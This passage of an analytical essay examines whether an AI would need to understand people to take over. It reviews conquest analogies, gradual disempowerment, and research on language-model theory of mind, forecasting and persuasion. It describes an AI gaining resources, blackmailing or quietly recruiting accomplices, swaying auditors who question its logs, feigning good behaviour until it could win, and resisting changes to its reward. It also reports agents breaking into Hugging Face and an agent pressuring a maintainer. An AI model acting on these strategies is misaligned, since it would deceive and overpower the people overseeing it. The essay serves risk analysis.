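The cat example is weaker than it looks because Hawking couldn't use language to bribe, blackmail or deceive his cat, as people can do to each other. The example also concerns a single contest, whereas takeover means control over a whole species' future. People often fail to make an individual cat do what they want, but they decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they have kittens. The emus eventually lost too. Australia offered people a bounty for killing them, which required knowing only that people respond to money, and hunters claimed over 57,000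 bounties in six months of 1934.

Ceglowski's deeper objection is that a very intelligent AI might be unable to think like a human, just as humans can't think like cats. He rejects the idea that a clever mind can simulate any simpler one the way a fast computer can imitate a slow one. He could well be right about an AI that had learned only from mathematics. But language models learn from trillions of words that people wrote, whereas humans have no writing by cats to learn from.

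In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how an AI might gain money and computers over the internet, then use persuasion or blackmail to get people to act for it. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each started with the power of one individual and gained a substantial share of all the power in the world. They did this without a useful theory of the brain.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows what a conqueror needs to know. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat an empire of millions. Partly through his interpreter, Malintzin, he learned which peoples resented the Aztecs, and one of them, the Tlaxcalans, supplied thousands of fighters. To win such allies, he needed to understand the grievances of particular peoples and their leaders. He also benefited from smallpox, which nobody on either side understood and which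 killed the emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520.

It's easy to read too much into these cases, because people remember the conquerors who succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons but without comparable allies, and only four of them got back to Spanish territory. Successful rulers also had advantages that an AI would lack, such as a body, a family and the ability to appeal to loyalty to a nation or religion they shared with their followers. So history supports the claim that someone can gain power over people without brain science, but it doesn't show that this would be easy for an AI.

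Ceglowski compares the study of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. He admires the alchemists, who ran careful experiments and got a lot right but couldn't measure gases precisely enough to discover the principles of chemistry. He may be right about the science of mind, but an AI could still learn how to influence people without knowing why its methods work.

Davis argues that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, because an AI that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in dealing with people. He finds this hopeful. If an AI understands morality that well, developers could choose a group of admirable people who are now dead and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions.

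MIRI replies that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Con artists, for example, rely on a precise sense of what honest people expect. Davis's proposal would usefully give developers a clear way to state what they want, but whether the AI obeys depends on the motives it acquired in training.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments can test this prediction. But even if it is correct, cooperation often serves a person's interests, at least in the short run. Someone who rents out a server or assembles a machine for good pay doesn't need much persuading and may not know that the customer is an AI.

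In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressured the maintainer of a program that others rely on, and the maintainer refused. This is a small piece of evidence that an agent may try to get its way through people as well as through code. One refusal doesn't show how often the tactic would work. If only one maintainer in 1,000 would give in, an agent that approached 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one who would.

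However, approaching so many people is conspicuous. If one in 100 reported it, the agent would be reported about 30 times while looking for its single accomplice. An AI that knew only statistical regularities might therefore find help but be discovered in the process. To recruit people quietly, it would need to know which of them were likely to agree, which requires a model of particular people.

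### Doing without cooperation

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide, because a leader could use AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials. Developers could also make AI systems secretly loyal to someone other than the government or army they appeared to serve.

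Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on small groups using AI to take power, which isn't an AI takeover because people remain in control. But an AI with its own goals could exploit the same arrangement. Once machines do the jobs that used to require people's consent, whoever controls the machines needs to know very little about what other people think.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a more extreme story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which an AI escapes its developer's control, acquires money, gets people to work for it, and later releases an engineered virus. Designing the virus would require knowledge of the human body, not the human mind. They don't claim to know how a real takeover would happen. They argue that one can predict the winner without predicting the moves, as when a strong chess program plays an amateur.

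But both players in a chess game start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who began without a queen and both rooks might well lose to a decent club player, and the critics argue that an AI would begin with a similar handicap, because people own the land, the weapons and the power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that superior skill can overcome this disadvantage, and the comparison with chess doesn't show that.

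Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* discusses another of Yudkowsky's comparisons, in which people build a skyscraper on top of an anthill. The builders don't hate the ants and know nothing about how ants think. This is the clearest case of gaining control without understanding those who lose it, but the builders don't depend on the ants for electricity or cranes. An AI would be in the same position only if machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves.

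Newport objects that nobody knows how to make current AI powerful enough to build cutting-edge computer systems on its own. Some of his evidence is out of date. He says that coding models struggle to go beyond basic demonstrations, but the best models now complete some programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. His conclusion is still reasonable for physical work. Robots can't yet cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, so they are a long way from replacing everyone who maintains a power grid. Until robots can do that work, an AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity supply, and for now its dependence on human workers protects people better than its ignorance of them does.

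### Holding control

An AI might not have to seize control if people handed it over for ordinary commercial reasons. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because firms need their work.

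If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments would also have much less reason to keep many people reasonably content if they lived on taxes from AI companies instead of depending on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voters could try to use the government to protect their incomes, but companies would be using their growing wealth to influence it too. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce one another until people can no longer change the outcome.

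They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In the absolute case, people struggle to get food or energy because AI systems can outbid them. Competition causes both, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, so no AI has to plot against people or understand them.

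Knowledge of people would make the process faster. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies already acquire it through A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of something to different visitors and keeps whichever works better. Suppose one headline gets 300 clicks from 10,000 people and another gets 420. The program keeps the second headline, even though the test doesn't show why people prefer it. If each round of testing improves the result by just 5%, 20 rounds make it about 2.65 times as effective. AI could run far more of these tests and invent the versions itself. By trial and error, it might find a weakness in human psychology that no psychologist had described.

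*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this kind of scenario assumes AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Making advanced chips requires stable trade and much skilled labour, so a society whose institutions were failing could also lose the ability to build better AI. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who assume that AGI will simply dissolve human institutions. Kulveit and colleagues do give a mechanism, but whether institutions would give way so completely is still a matter of judgement.

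Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that the word "intelligence" confuses capability, which is what an AI can do, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system by choosing what to connect it to, what to let it do without permission and when to check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability leads to power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions and regulation can keep the two separate.

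This is the best version of the argument that intelligence isn't power, because it explains what keeps intelligence from becoming power. It has two weaknesses. Sufficient technical skill can sometimes produce power directly, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access that nobody had decided to give them. People may also choose to give AI more power than is safe for everyone else.

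A shipping company, for example, might pay $10 for a person to check each decision its AI makes, when a bad decision costs $50,000. If the AI makes one bad decision in 2,000, checking prevents an average loss of $25 per decision, so it is worth the $10. Once the AI improves to one in 10,000, the average loss falls to $5, and the company saves money by removing the person. The calculation makes sense for the company, but it leaves out any harm to people outside the company. It also assumes that past mistakes are a good guide to future ones, which wouldn't be true of an AI that was waiting for an opportunity.

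Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that laws and insurers can make companies pay for those wider risks, as they do in aviation. They also expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies, so a slow start gives little assurance that institutions will keep up. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is gradual too, so the two sides disagree less about speed than about whether organisations that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't. Researchers could begin to test this by following similar companies over several years and recording which remove human checks and whether those companies take business from the rest.

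## How well AI systems predict and persuade people

An AI that needed people's help to take over would benefit from knowing what they believe, what they are likely to do and how to change their minds. Researchers have tested language models on all three. On average, the models now do well with strangers, sometimes better than experts, but there is much less evidence about whether they can do the same with a particular person over a long period.

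### False-belief tests

Psychologists often measure theory of mind with a false-belief test. In one version, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves the room, and Alice then moves the ball to a basket. The person taking the test has to say where Bob will look for the ball. The correct answer is the box, because Bob didn't see Alice move the ball. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983, and children usually start to pass it between about four and six years old.

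In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that the best language models did about as well as nine-year-olds on theory-of-mind tests. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details of Kosinski's stories but kept the principle. In one original story, a character who can't see inside a bag of popcorn reads its label, which says "chocolate", so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it contained chocolate. A system that had learned the usual answer without the reason for it would make the same mistake.

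Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories in smaller steps to find where models went wrong. The models often missed that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That is a gap in common sense, which is different from failing to understand that people can have false beliefs.

Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at detecting a faux pas, such as insulting some curtains without knowing that the listener has just bought them. Llama 2, a weaker model, did better than people at this. Follow-up tests showed that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit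 to that conclusion. Llama 2 apparently did well because it tended to assume that people were ignorant, which is correct in a faux pas.

Psychologists also test how well people reason about beliefs about beliefs, such as "You believe that she knows", which gets harder with each added layer. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that GPT-4 performed at an adult level overall and outperformed adults at six layers. Adults may struggle with six layers mainly because they lose track, which is less of a problem for a model that can refer back to the whole text.

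Many of these tests may have been in the models' training data. Standard false-belief stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a single success is weak evidence of theory of mind, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about GPT-4's results on older collections of tests.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reduced this problem by writing new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's changes. They found that models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, handled altered stories and wording more consistently than earlier models. They think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have not acquired a new kind of theory of mind.

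Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that researchers should rule out simpler explanations for a model's apparent theory of mind, such as learned associations, as animal researchers try to do. The explanation matters for takeover mainly because an AI that relied on associations might fail to deceive an overseer in an unfamiliar situation.

### Harder stories and tasks

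Models still struggle with longer stories that have more characters and events. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test about what people in a house believe and want. It scored 69.4%, and humans scored 82.5%. On another test, which involved several people acting and talking, it scored 58.6%, and humans scored 93.5%.

Yi and colleagues then had the model translate each story into a list of actions, and an ordinary program worked out the consequences. When the model could consult the program's record, its scores rose to 90.9% and 88.6%. The researchers concluded that the tests mostly expose trouble following events, not trouble reasoning about beliefs. But the record included which objects each character had seen and which remarks each had heard, and working that out is arguably a large part of theory of mind.

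Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, also found that models had trouble tracking who knows what. They asked models to list the relevant beliefs of every character in a story, because a model can get the final answer right while getting other beliefs wrong. For example, suppose a ball is moved from a box to a basket without Bob knowing. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to think so, because he doesn't know the ball moved.

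The best model scored about 62% at listing beliefs, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs. When the researchers supplied the beliefs and asked models only to classify them, the best score was about 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers after being checked against 21 stories that people had annotated, so some apparent errors may only be disagreements with another model.

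To mislead people, an AI would have to influence their beliefs, not just answer questions about them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs by controlling what characters saw. For example, a model might have to make a character named Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. It could let her watch the clock go into the cupboard, send her out of the room, and then take the clock out.

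GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its performance varied more than theirs when the setting of the same problem changed, for example from a hotel to a military base. Both people and models found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. The characters were much easier to manage than real people, because they only followed the model's instructions and never became suspicious.

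*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results when several AI agents had to work together in a simulated house. Each agent had private information and could send only a few messages, so it had to work out what its partners needed to know. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about their partners' knowledge. In most of the failures the researchers examined, agents withheld useful information, ignored what a partner could or couldn't do, or wasted messages.

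Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks largely from examples that current models had failed, so the results don't show that models can never coordinate. On the other half of the tasks, Gemini Flash succeeded in all three attempts 22.5% of the time. Still, the failures are a problem for scenarios in which millions of AIs conspire successfully, because AIs also have to keep track of what other AIs know.

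### Predicting experiments and public events

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Such an experiment might show some people an argument for a policy and measure how much their support changes. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear match. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 was in many cases more reliable than human experts at predicting the direction and relative strength of effects.

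A model's predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size. If three treatments change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the actual change. But someone choosing among several messages mainly needs to know which will work best.

Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was reproducing published results from its training data instead of predicting them. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished when the training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

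Chen, Hu and Lu's (2025) *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* describes a system that correctly predicted 78% of 276 experiments from well-known economics research. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, so they are closer to what an AI would need to predict outside a laboratory. However, leakage is harder to rule out here because a model could have read about the experiments during training. Published experiments also often find the effect that the researchers expected. The system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which matter a great deal in politics.

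In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the fine-tuning, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than the original model's and 13% better than GPT-4o's. Memorized text is unlikely to explain the improvement over the original model, because both versions were pretrained on the same text.

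Forecasting public events is a stricter test because a model can't have read about something that hasn't happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

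In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, scored better, at 0.081. The institute estimated that models would catch up in about a year if the trend continued, so the 2025 gap may already be out of date. Many of the questions are about prices, weather and other quantities, so the score doesn't measure only how well forecasters predict people.

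These results show that AI can make useful predictions about groups, which is a different task from predicting one person's next decision. Centaur could predict individual decisions in simple experiments, mostly when it had seen the person's earlier choices, but there is rarely a record of a hundred similar decisions by a minister.

### Changing people's minds

The largest study of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. They moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive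 than a 200-word message it had written.

That study didn't compare AI with skilled human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did. Across its four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or a human without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Three of the experiments were about political opinions.

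| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, practised on real participants and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, 48% of the people who initially opposed the position they heard supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

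Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's advantage from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

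Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These results count against part of that prediction, because AI clearly outperformed trained people in these conversations. But giving a few pence to a charity costs very little, and many donors would say it reflects their values. Nobody in the experiments had to risk a job or betray an employer.

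The effects also faded. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 study, they contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

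### Why the AI was persuasive

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Slowing the AI down also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims generally changed opinions more. This correlation doesn't show whether each claim helps a little, whether making more claims raises the chance that one suits the listener, or whether a long list just looks impressive.

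The 2025 study measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Additional effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a trained reward model, in open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
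| Choosing replies with a trained reward model, in leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed in their post-training, so a developer can change a model's persuasiveness considerably without making it bigger. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this more directly with the reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The system then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Like the invented haggling network, the reward model works without a theory of the people it predicts.

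More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive, because telling a model to invent information didn't significantly increase its effect. But in the 2026 study, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. An AI with no concern for the truth would therefore lose little by lying, at least in a short conversation where the listener can't easily check its claims.

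### How much tailoring adds

The evidence so far suggests that an AI can persuade people well without a detailed understanding of each person. In the 2025 study, some models received the participant's initial opinion and their explanation for it, and the more elaborate tailoring methods also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added less than a twentieth of the average effect, and no method added as much as one point.

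People who think tailoring has a larger effect often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people had short debates against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more strongly with the opponent's side were 81.2% higher than when two people debated without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

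The experiment didn't show that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, although the published article originally concluded that it did. Comparing each version of GPT-4 with people doesn't establish that one version beat the other. That takes a direct comparison, and in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* reported a calculation error in theirs. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal information, but the plausible range ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment was also too small to show that tailoring doesn't help. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, which had far more participants, detected a tiny effect.

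Tailoring also seems to make messages only slightly more persuasive when people read them without replying. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) mentions evidence that using demographic facts gives such messages a limited advantage, though it suggests that the effect could differ in longer conversations.

None of these experiments tested a detailed model of a person. Having ten years of someone's emails and knowing that she is in debt and resents her manager would be far more useful to a blackmailer than knowing that she is a 45-year-old graduate who votes Labour. The "untailored" models could also use whatever participants revealed about themselves during the conversation. The small effect therefore shows only that a few facts supplied in advance add little to an ordinary political argument.

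An AI attempting a takeover therefore probably wouldn't need a deep model of every voter to influence opinion on a large scale, but it could still need a deep model of a specific official to get that person to break the rules.

### From changing opinions to controlling institutions

The participants in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid. They discussed one issue with a stranger for about ten minutes, and nobody argued the other side in the same conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people may choose to have a long political discussion with an AI outside a survey. Experienced negotiators or trusted friends might also be more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers were.

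Suppose an AI wants a minister to let it run the electricity grid without human approval. The minister might find its arguments convincing at first, but over the following months she will also hear from engineers, lawyers and political opponents, some of whom may use AI to prepare their own arguments. She can't make the decision alone, and she may lose her job if the grid fails. If the AI shifts her opinion by 13 points but the shift falls to two points within the year, it may not be enough to get the change approved.

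The experiments might also underestimate AI's influence. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but only a few experiments have measured how even one conversation affects later opinions. Repeated conversations could keep an effect from fading, or they could make people bored or suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend studying repeated conversations.

It also doesn't matter that persuasion fades if an AI needs to change someone's mind only briefly. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI could influence its auditors. If an auditor who would normally investigate a suspicious log accepts the AI's long, confident explanation, the AI benefits even if the auditor has doubts a month later. An experiment on this would be more relevant to takeover than another political survey. It could give experienced auditors real evidence of misconduct, have an AI argue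 that nothing was wrong, and have a second AI or a colleague argue the opposite.

### Human text and human reactions

These abilities came mainly from training on what people have written and how they have responded, not from brain science. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training, with no special training in persuasion, the bigger models were more persuasive. Further training on conversations that showed how people's opinions changed, or on people's answers in earlier experiments, also helped.

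Hackenburg and colleagues also tested strategies from research on persuasion. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Another was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. Both worked significantly less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The models may have used the strategies badly, but their persuasiveness evidently didn't come from psychological theory.

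Social scientists still contributed a lot by devising the false-belief tests, running the experiments that models learned to predict, and collecting the reactions that trained the reward model. As with Centaur, though, they mostly supplied data and tests rather than a theory for engineers to build into the models.

Cognitive science may also help language models predict and persuade people through their training text, though this effect is harder to measure. That text includes psychology textbooks, sales manuals and probably thousands of papers on persuasion, so a model could learn a theory from it even if no engineer understood the theory. Researchers could estimate the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with text about psychology and one without, and comparing how well they predict and persuade people.

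## How an AI built like the brain would change the risk of takeover

Language models learned to predict and persuade people mostly by imitating human text. Steven Byrnes thinks this imitation also makes them fairly safe but will limit how capable they become. He expects a later kind of AI, one that learns the way the brain does, to overtake language models very suddenly and to be indifferent to whether people live or die. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

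In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, a post he revised in 2024, Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as AGI that uses the main algorithmic tricks that give people their general intelligence. It wouldn't need a sense of smell or artificial neurons that spike, and it wouldn't be a copy of a particular person's brain, as a whole brain emulation would be. Byrnes also counts an AGI as brain-like if its engineers reinvented these tricks without knowing that the brain uses them, so brain-like AGI could arrive even if neuroscientists contributed nothing.

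### A part that learns and a part that steers

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's division of the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, whose most important component is the cortex, starts out rather like a network with random weights and learns from experience. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and drives that shape what the learning subsystem learns. Byrnes places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

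He thinks the cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere, for vision as well as language. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and it let people invent farming and rockets without any evolved instinct for either. Those inventions are good evidence that the cortex can learn very unfamiliar things, but weaker evidence that it starts out blank. Zador and colleagues stress how much of the brain's organisation the genome specifies before any experience.

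An innate drive can't contain the idea of a bakery, because there were no bakeries when the drive evolved. On Byrnes's account, a child could come to want to visit one as follows:

1. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world, including what the bakery sells.
2. The child eats a bun, and the steering subsystem responds to the sugar with a reward.
3. The learning subsystem raises its estimate of the thoughts and situations that led to the reward, much as in temporal-difference learning.
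4. The child later thinks of going to the bakery. The idea now has a high estimated value, so it is appealing, and the child sets off.

AI researchers call this general design actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The model predicts a plan's consequences, the critic estimates how good they would be, and the actor proposes what to do.

In a machine, programmers would write the part that gives rewards. If they rewarded the machine for a growing bank balance instead of sugar, the same learning process would make it want money. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AGI to have "radically nonhuman motivations", even though it would work more like a human brain than any current AI does.

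The machine's desires might not match its reward either. A person can refuse heroin while knowing that it would feel wonderful, because the critic evaluates the plan before any reward arrives. A machine could similarly resist an engineer's attempt to change its reward function, if it judged the change by its existing desires.

### Why Byrnes expects language models to level off

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that imitating human text quickly gives a model impressive abilities but can't take it beyond what people already know. The brain doesn't have this limit. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a grammatical language created one, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

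Reinforcement learning could in principle take a model past this ceiling. Byrnes thinks that so far it has mostly made models better at choosing among behaviours they had already learned. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he gives some invented probabilities that a model will prove a difficult theorem:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10<sup>−50</sup> |
| After pre-training | 0.1% |
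| After training on people's or an AI's preferences | 1% |
| After training with automatic checks | 30% |

Pre-training accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first number and the last. But this count understates the value of the later stages, because a model that proves a theorem 30% of the time is far more useful than one that does so 0.1% of the time.

Byrnes makes a related point in the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will finish about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, so in practice never. If training raises the chance to 95% a step, the model will finish about 36% of the time. It will appear to have gained a new ability, although it could already take every step. Byrnes uses this example to question claims that reinforcement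 learning finds new ways of solving problems. But whether it does may matter less than he suggests, because an AI that becomes reliable at familiar steps could still do something nobody has done before.

Byrnes expects language models to plateau mainly because he thinks they lack a kind of "figuring things out" that people manage over long periods. A scientist who discovers a mistake permanently updates what she knows and builds on the correction for years, but a released model can usually keep such a correction only in its notes or its current text. He thinks language models could not, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He says he is stating this limit as an opinion and not defending it.

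Results from 2026 rule out a low ceiling on what language models can do. The best models now complete some day-long programming tasks, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of many unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Language models have also produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could quickly understand this result using concepts they already had. He contrasts it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in about three days.

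That is a much higher standard than most people would set for innovation, and most human mathematicians don't meet it either. No result so far tests the limit Byrnes has in mind. A test would require an AI to keep building on its own discoveries over a project lasting many months. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to predict from this limit what language models won't do. He is confident that they won't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but an AI wouldn't have to do all of that to take over.

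### The exchange with Dileep George

Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who earlier co-founded two brain-inspired AI companies, agrees with much of this. He compares language models to the airships of the early 1900s, which were big and successful while a few people were still working on aeroplanes. He hopes to discover how the cortex learns. In 2024 Byrnes published a long response to a podcast interview with George, asking him to first help work out how to give a machine that learns this way safe motives.

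George expects AGI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt. Byrnes thinks almost nobody will be paying attention at first, because language models will be better at nearly everything while a brain-like algorithm is weak, and only a few specialists will read the papers about it. By the time it is impressive enough to attract attention, dangerous versions may be a couple of years away or less. An AI that wanted power might also behave well until it could win, so people might not get a weak, failed takeover attempt as a warning.

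George also wants strong AI to remain a tool. Byrnes asks whether AGIs will eventually found and run nearly all companies. Most owners might prefer to make decisions themselves, but one owner could let AGIs start 100,000 businesses at once and reinvest the profits. The people who gave up the most control would then outcompete the rest, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment.

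Experience with language models partly supports George. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm was limited, and investigators could study the incident. But it happened because a large company was already running capable agents at scale. Whether a brain-like AGI would give similar warnings depends on the time between its first useful version and its first dangerous one.

### The brain's computing power

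Byrnes expects that time to be short partly because he thinks brain-like AGI will need very little hardware. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so learning everything a 32-year-old has learned would take

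10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That would be enough to take 500 brain-like learners from birth to age 32.

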